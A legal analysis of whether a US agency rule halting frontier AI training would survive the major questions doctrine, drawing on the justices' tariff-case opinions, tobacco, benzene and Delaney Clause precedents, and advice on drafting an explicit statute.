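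Gorsuch accused Kagan of applying the major questions doctrine under another name. He pointed out that she had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases, but was now asking whether the power was new and whether Congress would really have granted it. Kagan replied that she almost regretted to tell him that she was not a convert. Her method will sometimes favor the executive and sometimes not, because statutes differ. But the Volokh Conspiracy's *An MQD Receipt Justice Gorsuch Overlooked* (2026) notes that she and Sotomayor have signed at least one opinion that expressly relied on the doctrine.

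An agency acting under a new AI safety law would probably have these three votes. Kagan objected in *West Virginia* that the Court was stopping Congress from relying on expert agencies, and she has said that Congress can hardly foresee what AI will need. But one factor in her common-sense test is whether Congress has ever delegated such a power, or would be likely to. A developer would say that Congress has never let an agency stop all of an industry's most advanced work based on just the word "safe". The agency would answer that Congress has long let the FDA keep unproven drugs off the market, though in much more specific language.

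Jackson would also consider the committee reports that explain a bill. In the tariff case she relied on reports from 1941 and 1977, which described a power to control and freeze foreign property. If a Senate report on an AI law said that the agency might have to refuse every application for years, that could be enough to convince her that Congress had authorized a halt. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh would give the report little or no weight.

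### The four clues

Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined, contains the fullest account of how to test a statute for clarity. In his view, the doctrine matters only when a statute's general words cover the power and the government would ordinarily win. A court must then decide whether those general words are also clear authorization. Kavanaugh draws four clues from the earlier cases, and Gorsuch had listed much the same ones in 2022:

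1. The age of the statute and the novelty of its use. A court is suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old law.
2. The executive's past readings. If agencies used the law for decades without claiming the power, they probably did not have it.
3. The fit with the agency's expertise. The CDC, a health agency, lost when it tried to regulate evictions.
4. The vagueness of the text. Congress does not usually grant a major power in obscure or roundabout language.

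The tariff case shows how little the clues settle by themselves. Kavanaugh thought that all four favored the President, and Gorsuch thought that only the fit with expertise did. They disagreed mostly about 1971, when President Nixon put a 10% tariff on most imports. Government lawyers later defended that tariff under an older law containing the same words, "regulate" and "importation". Kavanaugh believed that everyone in 1977 knew from this episode what the phrase covered. Gorsuch saw a single use in 85 years, which the Supreme Court had never reviewed. He also warned that the clues are not a complete checklist, and that an agency can satisfy one and still lose. Barrett had described very similar indicators in *Nebraska*, but *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, a *California Law Review* essay, notes that she did not directly refer to them in the tariff case.

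If the agency relies on an existing statute, the clues mostly weigh against it. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, and stopping AI development would be a new use for it. The executive has used the act to collect information about training, which shows that officials thought it had some application to AI, but a halt goes much further than a reporting duty. The agency's claim to expertise depends on who issues the standard, since Commerce Department staff who have worked on testing models would look better qualified than consumer protection lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission. The word "allocate" appears in a central provision rather than an obscure one, but that provision contains nothing about preventing a dangerous product.

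The general-safety version does much better. A law passed to deal with advanced AI is not an old statute put to a new use. There has been no earlier practice, so the law's silence about it proves nothing. Congress would presumably give the work to an agency that understands AI. Whether the text is too vague is arguable. Kavanaugh described the tariff power as an elephant in an "elephant hole", meaning a large power in a provision meant to grant large powers, and an instruction to make advanced AI safe could fit that description.

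Gorsuch reads the last clue differently from Kavanaugh, and their disagreement would matter most here. He counts both broad and cryptic language against the government, because Congress can pass a broad phrase without considering everything it might cover. A senator could vote for "safe" AI expecting security audits and test reports, not a halt to frontier training. If most justices share that worry, the general-safety version loses even with three clues in its favor.

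### Emergencies, national security and foreign affairs

A government defending a halt would probably call it an emergency measure. It could argue that Congress writes emergency laws broadly because nobody can predict the next emergency, so judges should read them broadly.

The Court rejected this argument in *Nebraska*, with all six conservative justices in the majority. Roberts rejected it again in the tariff case, quoting Justice Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson wrote that in 1952, when the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Roberts added that dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 act are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

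The government had suggested that courts should read statutes generously when those statutes address the most serious problems. Roberts answered that a law about a major problem does not necessarily grant every major power that might help with it, and that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". An agency that defended a halt by pointing to the danger of human extinction would be making nearly the same argument that he rejected.

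Foreign affairs are a more promising route, because the three dissenters would not apply the doctrine there at all. Kavanaugh reasoned that Congress usually gives presidents wide discretion abroad, so a broad grant should not surprise a judge. He relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court held that a general authorization to use military force covered the detention of an American who had fought with the Taliban, even though the law did not mention detention and the government was holding him in the United States. Kavanaugh has also written that the doctrine does not belong in "national security or foreign policy contexts", a phrase that could cover an order issued under a defense statute and citing Chinese espionage or the theft of models.

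Kavanaugh would probably not extend the foreign affairs exception to a halt on domestic training, at least for the standard as written. He emphasized that the emergency powers act expressly concerns foreign affairs and that tariffs do not apply to goods made in America. The training standard, however, applies to American companies operating in the United States. Gorsuch objected that climate change and the pandemic were global threats too, and that the Court had applied the doctrine to both. Kavanaugh joined the majority in those cases, so he must think that a worldwide danger doesn't by itself turn a domestic rule into foreign policy. Even if he exempted the halt, the government would still have to win on the best reading of its statute, and it probably could not do that under the Defense Production Act.

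Gorsuch would allow a narrower exception. In his view, the doctrine does not apply when a President uses only powers that the Constitution gives the office, and it "may speak with less force" where the President and Congress share authority, as they do over the armed forces. That exception would comfortably cover a presidential order that stopped the Pentagon from training its own models, but not a halt on commercial developers, because Congress holds the power to regulate business within the country. An agreement with China to stop training would strengthen the government's case, since presidents negotiate treaties, but enforcing it against private American companies would still depend largely on what Congress had enacted.

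### Whether the doctrine now matters less

Levin, who had attacked the doctrine in 2024, argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, July 2026) that it may prove less significant than it once seemed. Kagan reached the same result as Roberts without the doctrine, for essentially the same reasons, and nothing in Roberts's opinion indicates that he would have voted differently without it. Levin also thinks Barrett has reduced the doctrine to ordinary interpretation, which makes her support "nominal at best".

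He has a good case about the tariffs, but Kavanaugh disagreed. Kavanaugh was confident that a majority would have upheld the tariffs in an ordinary statutory case, and he pointed out that only Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson had said that the phrase's ordinary meaning excludes tariffs.

Levin's forecast is weaker for a domestic rule such as the training standard. Kavanaugh called himself a "strong proponent" of the doctrine and dissented in the tariff case because he found that the authorization was clear and that the case concerned foreign affairs. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama*, all three dissenters had joined the decisions against the government in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*. With Roberts and Gorsuch, they make five votes for applying the doctrine to domestic rules, even without Barrett. A domestic halt on AI training would probably reunite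 the doctrine's supporters, who split over the tariffs.

Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, who had urged the Court to clarify the doctrine, offers a more careful count. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, he finds that at least five justices, and probably six, think significance alone does not trigger the doctrine. On this view, the claimed power must also be new and transform the agency's role. This would help the general-safety version, since an agency created to keep AI safe could say it was doing its assigned job. Three of the six reject the doctrine altogether, so they have hardly endorsed this test, but an agency needs only their votes. It would be harder to persuade Roberts or Barrett that a power to stop an industry's next generation of products is not transformative.

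Sarinsky also counts at least five justices, and perhaps eight, who treat the doctrine as an aid to finding a statute's best meaning rather than as an extra hurdle. Eight seems too many, because Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine is distinct from routine interpretation and makes a difference only where the government would otherwise win, which describes an extra hurdle. If we count Thomas and Alito with Kavanaugh and add Gorsuch, four justices favor a hurdle and four (Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson) would look for the best reading. Roberts is somewhere between them. Sarinsky notes that Roberts quoted Barrett's *Nebraska* opinion three times and none of Gorsuch's opinions on the doctrine. But Roberts also wrote in *West Virginia* that an agency needs more than a merely plausible textual basis.

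### The lower courts and the present Court

The tariff case would give a trial judge hearing a challenge to the training standard little new law to apply. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts generally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, under *Marks v. United States* (1977). Kavanaugh doubts that Roberts's discussion of the doctrine is binding under that rule, at least in foreign affairs, because six justices would not apply the doctrine there. For a domestic regulation, the judge would still have to follow the majority opinions in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, which the tariff case did not disturb.

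Even before February 2026, according to Sarinsky, those opinions had left lower courts confused about when the doctrine applies and what it does, and some courts invoked it on the basis of economic or political significance alone. After the ruling, President Trump reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and by July, according to Levin, challengers had taken those to court too. These cases may offer little guidance on a halt to AI training, because the tariff statutes that Kavanaugh listed as alternatives mostly mention duties or surcharges explicitly. A dispute under them is therefore more likely to concern whether the President met their conditions than whether Congress granted a tariff power at all.

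The same nine justices sat on the Court in November 2026. Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) reported that Alito had been considering retirement but planned to stay for the current term. *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (Stanton, 2026), written after the midterm elections, noted that neither Alito nor Thomas had retired and that the new Democratic majority in the Senate could block any nominee from President Trump. A lawsuit over a rule issued in 2027 might not reach the Court for another year or two, so its membership could change before then. If a Democratic president replaced either man, the general-safety version would probably gain a vote, but the existing-statute version would still be at serious risk of losing.

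### How the votes might fall

If the agency relied on an existing statute, it could lose all nine votes. Six justices would probably find no clear authorization, and the other three might well conclude that the statute, on its best reading, does not authorize a halt.

The general-safety version would be a much closer case. The agency could expect to win Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson and to lose Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, so it would need two of the remaining three. Roberts and Kavanaugh accepted a general safety power in *Biden v. Missouri*, and Barrett is open to indirect clues of authorization. But the training standard would stop frontier training altogether, while the vaccine mandate in *Missouri* let hospitals keep working. The agency would probably lose unless the law showed some sign that Congress had considered a halt. No justice has addressed such a rule, so every entry in this table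 is an inference from earlier opinions and votes.

| Justices | Existing-statute version (inferred) | General-safety version (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | Against: an old law with no specific words about stopping training | Against: "safe" is too general to grant an extraordinary power |
| Roberts | Against: a vast and unprecedented claim | Probably against: Congress would keep so large a tradeoff for itself |
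| Barrett | Against: not the natural reading | Uncertain: depends on whether other provisions hint at long refusals |
| Kavanaugh | Probably against, unless he treats the halt as national security or foreign policy | Uncertain: most of the four clues help the agency, but the text is broad |
| Thomas and Alito | Probably against, with the same possible exception | Probably against: both rejected the general safety power in *Biden v. Missouri* |
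| Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson | Probably against, on an ordinary reading | Probably for, if the law as a whole supports a broad reading |

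## What happened when no product could meet a safety standard

Courts have decided cases about cigarettes, an industrial chemical and two cosmetic dyes that could not pass a strict safety test, and the results depended heavily on the statute. Agencies lost when they claimed sweeping power from general language about safety, but judges enforced approval requirements and zero-risk rules that Congress had written, sometimes reluctantly.

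### How a modest tobacco rule became a ban

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule to keep tobacco away from children. Adults could still buy cigarettes, but the rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of customers under 27, ended free samples, and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text. The draft had drawn more than 700,000 public comments, a record for the agency, according to LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated copy of the later Supreme Court opinion.

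The FDA relied on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine affects the body, so the agency classified it as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it.

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor used the agency's own evidence against it:

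1. The 1938 act requires any drug or device on the market to be safe and effective for its intended use.
2. The FDA had found that tobacco was dangerous and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year.
3. No instructions on a packet could make smoking safe, and the agency could never find the "reasonable assurance" of safety that it needed to approve a high-risk device. If cigarettes were devices, the FDA would therefore have to ban them.
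4. Congress had ruled out a ban. Since 1965 it had passed six laws on tobacco and health, which dealt with matters such as warnings and advertising and assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.
5. Cigarettes therefore did not fit the act, and the FDA had no authority over them.

In 1972 the FDA's commissioner told Congress that if the act covered cigarettes, they would have to come off the market because "it would be impossible to prove they were safe". To avoid that result, the FDA argued in 1996 that cigarettes were "safe" as the act used the word, since a ban would cause severe withdrawal and create a black market in even more dangerous cigarettes. O'Connor accepted that this might be sensible health policy, but she thought the agency had to weigh the product's own benefits to the user's health against its risks. A toxic cancer drug can pass that test because it helps some patients more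 than it harms them.

Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, rejected the third step. He argued that the act let the FDA choose among remedies, so it could find cigarettes dangerous and still restrict them rather than ban them. O'Connor replied that the agency may regulate many dangerous products without banning them, but may not conclude that a device has no safe therapeutic use and then leave it on sale.

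The first three steps apply easily to the training standard, which would also require the agency to refuse. Unlike the FDA, which was trying to avoid a ban, the AI agency would be seeking the halt.

The fourth step does not apply to AI training, because Congress has no comparable history of protecting it. Congress described tobacco marketing in a federal statute as "one of the greatest basic industries of the United States". The closest equivalent for AI is probably the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose purposes include continued American leadership in AI research. A developer would certainly cite it, but the act mostly coordinates and supports research. It also promotes "trustworthy" AI, so an agency could argue that a safety requirement is consistent with it.

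A standard issued under an existing statute would be harder to defend than it is now if Congress passed a narrower AI law, such as one that required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but gave nobody the power to stop a training run. A developer could then argue, as the tobacco companies did, that Congress had dealt with the problem in its own way and expected the industry to carry on.

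Even without tobacco's history, the agency would have to deal with the last part of O'Connor's opinion, which many lawyers regard as the start of the major questions doctrine. She wrote that in "extraordinary cases" a court should hesitate before concluding that Congress has delegated a decision by leaving a statute ambiguous. One of her reasons was that the FDA claimed it could ban cigarettes entirely if it found no reasonable assurance of safety, though it had no plan to do so. The Court held against the FDA a power it had claimed but not used, much as it later did to the EPA in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

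Levin, in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, cautions against reading too much into this passage. The case was extraordinary because of the poor fit between cigarettes and the act, the FDA's decades of denying that it had the power, and tobacco's unusual politics, and O'Connor did not say which of these mattered most. She also spent about nine-tenths of the opinion on other arguments. An AI agency could reasonably argue that little of the precedent remains without tobacco's history. That argument would have been stronger in 2000, before later opinions turned the passage into a general rule. In the 2026 tariff case, the part of the Supreme Court's opinion that three justices supported still relied on it.

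### The power Congress gave, and the power it kept

The FDA had no authority over ordinary cigarettes for nine years after the decision, until Congress granted it in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L. L. C.* (2025) describes the Act in detail.

Under the 2009 act, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell any tobacco product that was not on the American market on February 15, 2007. The agency must refuse unless the applicant shows that the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

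Congress had removed the contradiction by dropping the word "safe". The FDA now considers the whole population, including how many smokers would give up their existing products and how many non-smokers would start using the new one. O'Connor had not allowed this approach under the 1938 act. A new product can pass by doing less harm than the cigarettes people already smoke. Paragraph (b) of the training standard is much harder to meet, because a developer could not satisfy it by showing that its next model would be less dangerous than its last one.

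Congress also kept the largest decision for itself. Section 387g(d)(3) of title 21 bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes or all products in several other traditional classes, and from requiring a tobacco product's nicotine yield to be zero. Congress cited "the importance of a decision" of this kind as its reason.

Both sides in a lawsuit over the general-safety version could use this provision. A developer would argue that Congress thought an industry-wide ban too important to delegate, even when it created an approval system for a product known to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. The developer would say a judge should therefore hesitate to find a similar power in the words "ensure that advanced AI is safe". The agency would answer that Congress knows how to withhold a power to ban and did not do so in the AI law. That argument has some force on an ordinary reading, but much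 less under the major questions doctrine, because silence is not clear authorization.

### More than a million refusals

E-cigarettes were barely on the American market when Congress chose its 2007 cut-off date. In 2016 the FDA declared them tobacco products, which made it illegal to keep selling most of them without approval. The agency postponed enforcement to give companies time to apply, and a court eventually set September 9, 2020 as the deadline for applications.

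More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products. The FDA estimated that it refused 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products in its first wave of decisions. Two of the refused companies sold liquids with flavors such as "Iced Blackberry Lemonade" and "Blueberry Parfait". The agency thought that such flavors attracted children, and it wanted strong evidence that they helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored products would. Neither company had a randomized trial or a study following users over time, either of which could have provided that evidence.

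The companies complained that the FDA had changed the test. At a public meeting in 2018, the agency had told applicants that it would not require any "specific studies". It had also called marketing plans critical to an application, then declined to evaluate these companies' plans "for the sake of efficiency". The Fifth Circuit agreed that the FDA had pulled a "regulatory switcheroo", as Howe reported in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. In a footnote, the court added that the FDA's mass refusals had imposed a "de facto ban on flavored e-cigarettes" without the public notice and comment that the 2009 act required.

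In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Justice Alito found that the guidance was vague but contained no promise that any particular kind of evidence would be enough, so the refusals were consistent with it. The agency no longer disputed that it should have considered the marketing plans, and the Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether that mistake was harmless. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) points out that the test for harmless agency mistakes is still unclear.

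An AI agency could easily overstate this victory, because the Court decided only whether the FDA had acted arbitrarily and capriciously. It did not decide whether the FDA had to make a rule before refusing so many applications, which was the basis of the "de facto ban" footnote. Outside groups had also argued that the refusals violated the major questions doctrine and that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its power to the FDA. The Court declined to consider those arguments and said its opinion implied no view of them.

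The case does give an AI agency evidence that judges can accept refusals on an enormous scale once Congress has put the burden of proof on the applicant, and that they can tolerate some vagueness about what would count as proof. It is also not unusual for an agency to refuse an application because it does not know enough. Alito noted that, under the 1938 act, the FDA must refuse a new drug if it has "insufficient information" about safety, and paragraph (c) of the training standard treats doubt in much the same way.

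But Congress wrote the approval requirement and the burden of proof for drugs and tobacco. In the express-halt version of the training standard, Congress would have done the same for AI, so the e-cigarette case would be a useful precedent. In the general-safety and existing-statute versions, the agency would have invented both.

Companies could also meet the e-cigarette standard. By the time of the ruling, the FDA had authorized some tobacco-flavored and menthol products, so a rejected company could see what a successful application looked like. An AI agency would have no such example to show developers.

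The agency would also have to be careful about encouraging developers. If its guidance suggested that a well-made safety case would probably be enough, and it then refused every one, developers would have a stronger complaint than the e-cigarette companies did. The Court assumed, without deciding, that an agency must explain itself when it departs from informal guidance. The agency could avoid this problem by announcing from the start that it expected to refuse everyone, but that announcement would be the developers' best evidence that it was claiming the power to halt the industry.

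### The benzene limit

Benzene, a component of gasoline and a raw material for many chemicals, causes leukemia at high exposures. For most of the 1970s, federal rules allowed workplace air to average 10 parts per million of benzene over an eight-hour day. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million.

OSHA had little direct evidence that exposure at or below 10 parts per million caused leukemia. It relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, under which it assumed that no exposure was safe unless the industry proved otherwise. It then set the limit at the lowest level companies could feasibly reach without endangering the industry's survival.

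The Supreme Court rejected the limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without regarding their lives as unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk that the new limit would reduce. As a rough guide, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapor might well be.

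The Supreme Court plurality also rejected OSHA's treatment of the burden of proof. It concluded that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove that a safe level existed, instead of meeting its own duty to show that a stricter limit was needed. Stevens thought that OSHA's reading would give it "unprecedented power over American industry", and he would not assume that Congress had intended this without a "clear mandate". Supporters of the major questions doctrine often count his opinion among its precursors.

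Of these cases, this one is the most dangerous for the general-safety version. OSHA read a statute about safe workplaces to mean that doubt counted against industry, and paragraph (c) of the training standard does the same. The AI agency would go further than OSHA, because its standard applies even if no developer can comply. OSHA required only what companies could feasibly achieve, so factories kept using benzene.

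The agency could try to make the finding Stevens wanted. He did not expect OSHA to wait for deaths or to calculate a risk exactly, and he let it rely on reputable scientific opinion and lean towards overprotection when the data were uncertain. OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, but not that the harm would probably happen. If the evidence persuaded an AI agency that the next generation of models had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people, the expected toll would be at least 1,000 deaths, and few judges would call that risk trivial.

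An AI agency would have a harder time getting evidence than OSHA, which could study workers who had already breathed benzene. The agency can test existing models, but its estimate of the risk from a model that nobody has trained would rest largely on expert judgment, and the experts disagree. Uncertainty alone would not satisfy the plurality or the consumer protection statutes.

Justice Marshall's dissent contains the best reply. Writing for four justices, he argued that when science cannot yet measure a danger, requiring proof of significant risk puts the burden of the uncertainty on workers. The case for the training standard is close to this, with the public in place of workers. Marshall's view was also less marginal than the result suggests, because only four justices accepted Stevens's reading of the statute. The ninth, Justice Rehnquist, voted against OSHA because he thought Congress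 had delegated too much. An early case comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing" and a major setback for the agency.

After this setback, OSHA compiled estimates of the leukemia risk and readopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. An AI agency that lost for the same reason could also go back and gather evidence, but only if the court had left it some power to stop training.

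### The clause that allowed no risk

Congress has occasionally demanded absolute safety. In 1958 it barred the FDA from treating a food additive as safe if tests found it caused cancer in people or animals, and it later enacted nearly identical rules for color additives and for drugs given to farm animals. Lawyers call all three the Delaney Clause, after Representative James Delaney. The clause does not mention the size of the risk or the benefits of the additive.

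By the 1980s, chemists could detect dangers far smaller than the legislators of 1958 had probably imagined. The FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. According to Cane's case summary, *Public Citizen v. Young*, the estimated risk was one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The agency regarded any lifetime risk below one in a million as too small to matter, and both dyes fell below that threshold.

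A consumer group sued the FDA and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Judges normally presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters, but Judge Williams concluded "with some reluctance" that this clause did not allow it. He thought Congress might sensibly have chosen a rigid rule for dyes, since society loses little when a dye is banned and Congress could change the law if the science changed.

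The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The EPA had continued to permit residues of four cancer-causing pesticides in processed food because it considered the risk negligible, and the court held that the clause did not allow this. The Justice Department was equally strict in its *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995), which considered an exception for animal drugs that leave "no residue" in meat. The Department advised that the FDA could not find "no residue" where a test had detected a residue of concern, even one below the level of significant risk.

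In the benzene case, Stevens read the general word "safe" to allow insignificant risks, while the judges applying the Delaney Clause enforced a zero-risk rule even though the dangers were nearly nonexistent. The general-safety version of the training standard resembles the benzene statute, and the express-halt version resembles the Delaney Clause. Courts would probably not soften an express halt just because they found it extreme, and they might not let the agency soften it either. If the agency approved a training run merely because the risk looked small, a safety group could sue, as Public Citizen did over the dyes.

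The comparison has limits. Nobody in the Delaney cases argued that the agency had claimed too much power, since the FDA and the EPA were trying to be more lenient than the statute allowed. The Delaney clause also applies only after someone has found that a substance causes cancer, while paragraph (c) requires refusal when nobody has found anything definite. Congress has often banned things that failed a test, but a law that bans an entire class of work because no adequate test exists would be much more unusual, and a judge might look harder for proof that Congress meant it.

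Absolute rules have also fared worse in Congress than in court. In 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, then the main artificial sweetener in diet drinks, after studies found bladder cancer in rats. Consumers protested, and by the end of the year Congress had suspended the ban. In 1996, four years after *Les v. Reilly*, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. Congress could also end a halt on AI training that had survived every lawsuit, once the halt hurt voters or companies.

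### One product and a general-purpose technology

All of these regulators dealt with narrower products than a frontier model, which has no single intended use. A drug company proves that its product is safe for particular patients at a particular dose, and the label limits its use to those patients. A dye maker barred from using one red can use another.

O'Connor found that no directions could make cigarettes safe, and an agency could say much the same of a model whose dangerous abilities come with its useful ones. The agency cannot approve such a model only for tax returns and expect the label to stop a criminal from using it for something else. That helps it explain why it cannot use an ordinary approval test. A developer could answer that a halt would therefore affect every industry that expected to use the next model, which makes the claimed power larger than any power over cigarettes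 or benzene.

The developer also has a narrower argument that could succeed without the major questions doctrine. Under the 1938 act, as O'Connor read it, a product is safe if its health benefits to the user outweigh its risks. Paragraph (b) of the training standard doesn't count benefits, so a model that would probably cure several diseases fails if anyone's use of it might cause a catastrophe. A judge who gave "safe" a similar meaning in a new AI law could strike down that definition and make the agency weigh benefits too. The agency might still refuse every application, but it would have to explain each time why the risks outweighed the benefits.

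## Whether an explicit statute solves the problem, and what it must say

A new law could remove most of the doubt about the training standard, but only if its words cover a halt. Congress could choose among three kinds of clause:

1. The general-safety version might read: "The Agency shall issue the standards necessary to ensure that advanced artificial intelligence is safe."
2. The express-halt version might read: "The Agency shall prohibit every person from beginning a covered training run until it finds that the developer has proved, beyond substantial doubt, that the resulting model will be safe. This prohibition applies even if no developer can offer that proof and all covered training in the United States stops."
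3. A congressional ban might read: "No person shall begin a covered training run before January 1, 2030."

The express halt and the ban would also need to define a covered training run, for example as one that uses more than 10^27 operations.

### A ban that Congress makes itself

The ban does not trigger the major questions doctrine because it leaves no major decision to an agency. Officials would investigate violations and take offenders to court, but they would be enforcing a choice Congress had made.

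An agency could still create a dispute over the statute's scope. If the law didn't define "training run", officials might apply the term to every company that adapts an existing model to its own data. They would then be claiming power over thousands of firms, and a judge could apply the doctrine to that claim or simply find that the statute doesn't cover those firms. A numerical definition would prevent most such disputes.

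A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Congress would both start and end the moratorium, so developers would have no agency finding to challenge. But the bill would stop only new construction, so developers could continue to train models in the data centers they already have.

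The main drawback of a ban is that it is rigid. If researchers learned how to prove a model safe in 2028, a developer would have to wait until 2030 or persuade Congress to change the law. An express halt avoids this by letting an agency approve a training run once someone can prove the model safe.

### An order to stop training

The express-halt clause should satisfy every account of the doctrine that a current justice has given. Gorsuch wants words that specifically describe the power, and "prohibit" and "training run" do. Barrett and Kagan would look for the most natural reading, and it is hard to think of another. Roberts expects Congress to make the largest tradeoffs itself, which it would have done here. The word "shall" also helps, because it is hard to argue that an agency read a power into the statute when the statute requires the agency to use it.

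A developer could still argue from the text, most strongly by relying on the more lenient readings of "safe" in the benzene and tobacco cases. Those readings might force the agency to approve some training runs. Congress can prevent this by defining "safe", as paragraph (b) of the training standard does.

The developer could also cite the maxim that the law does not compel the impossible. That argument is weaker because a developer can obey the clause by not training. The clause's second sentence is there mainly to show that Congress knew what would happen.

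### Whether "safe" is enough

Advocates are already asking for something close to the general-safety clause. In a September 2026 letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund urged Senate leaders to empower the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI".

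Suppose Congress enacted the model clause and an agency used it to issue the training standard. The law would be new and written for this technology, and the agency would also have a decent argument from the verb "ensure." To ensure safety is to guarantee it, which is more than promoting it or reducing risk. If nobody knows how to make the next model safe, an agency that lets a developer train it has not ensured that the model is safe.

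The developer would answer that a standard normally tells people how to do something, and that Congress uses other words when it wants to stop them. For example, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on the oversight of frontier developers, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order "suspending or restricting" the development of a model. The justices reasoned similarly in the tariff case, noting that Congress says "duty" when it lets a President set one. An unpassed bill is much weaker evidence than the tariff statutes were, but the comparison would be a good one if Congress enacted both provisions.

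The coalition's letter could also help the developer a little. The coalition asked for binding standards, independent evaluations, mandatory audits and the preservation of state laws, but not for a halt, although it described the risks as plausibly existential. Advocates' requests are poor evidence of what a statute means, but these suggest that many people who support "safety standards" expect training to continue under them.

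Those mixed expectations make a general clause easier to pass, but they are also why Gorsuch would not read it as authorizing a halt. Kagan might reply that Congress often agrees on a goal and leaves the method to experts, and that the Constitution allows this.

The bare clause would probably fail, but Congress could fix it by adding one sentence: "These standards may prohibit covered training, including all such training in the United States." This follows the second option in Kavanaugh's 2019 formula, in which Congress expressly delegates the major question to the agency. The agency could then choose between a halt and something milder. Roberts, Barrett and Kavanaugh would probably find the added sentence clear enough. But it would give the agency more discretion than the express-halt clause does, which makes it more vulnerable to the constitutional objection that Congress has delegated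 too much.

### Words that a drafter should settle

A law meant to stop training should use the word "training" in its prohibition. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to begin a training run, but it prohibits only deployment, which means giving people outside the company access to a system. A developer that broke every other rule in the bill would owe heavy fines, but the bill would not forbid it from starting another training run.

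A statute that covers "development" is better than one that covers "deployment", but the word still leaves room for argument. The FRONTIER Act covers the "development" of a frontier model, then defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Since no such model exists before a run begins, a developer could argue that officials may interrupt further work on a finished model but may not prevent a new one. That reading is probably too narrow, because the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated" training. A clause that forbids anyone to "begin a covered training run" would avoid the dispute.

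The drafter should also write "prohibit" rather than "regulate", "license" or "set conditions for". This difference decided the Alabama liquor cases, and the student loan case shows that a modern court may read a mild verb as a limit. "Suspend" would work for a short halt, but opponents could object that an agency cannot suspend something for ten years.

Without the sentence about impossibility, a developer could argue that, despite the word "prohibit", Congress expected the proof to become available soon and wanted the agency to adjust the test until somebody passed. The FRONTIER Act contains a modest version of that sentence. An emergency order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, but the bill says the availability of such action "shall not be a precondition" to an order, so the Secretary could stop a model even if no one knew how to fix it.

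Congress should state both who bears the burden of proof and how much proof is enough, and a drafter could easily forget the second part. If the statute required only that the developer prove safety, a judge might apply the usual civil standard, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely than not. Suppose experts gave a new model a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer would win easily, because the model would be 95% likely to be safe. That standard would allow most of the runs the law's supporters wanted to stop. Congress could prevent this by requiring proof "beyond substantial doubt" or by setting a numerical threshold, such as a chance of catastrophe below one in a million.

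The definition of safety matters just as much. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion. The same model would fail under paragraph (b) of the training standard, which doesn't count benefits. An agency acting under a statute like the FRONTIER Act could not easily adopt the stricter definition, because Congress would already have decided that benefits should be weighed against risk.

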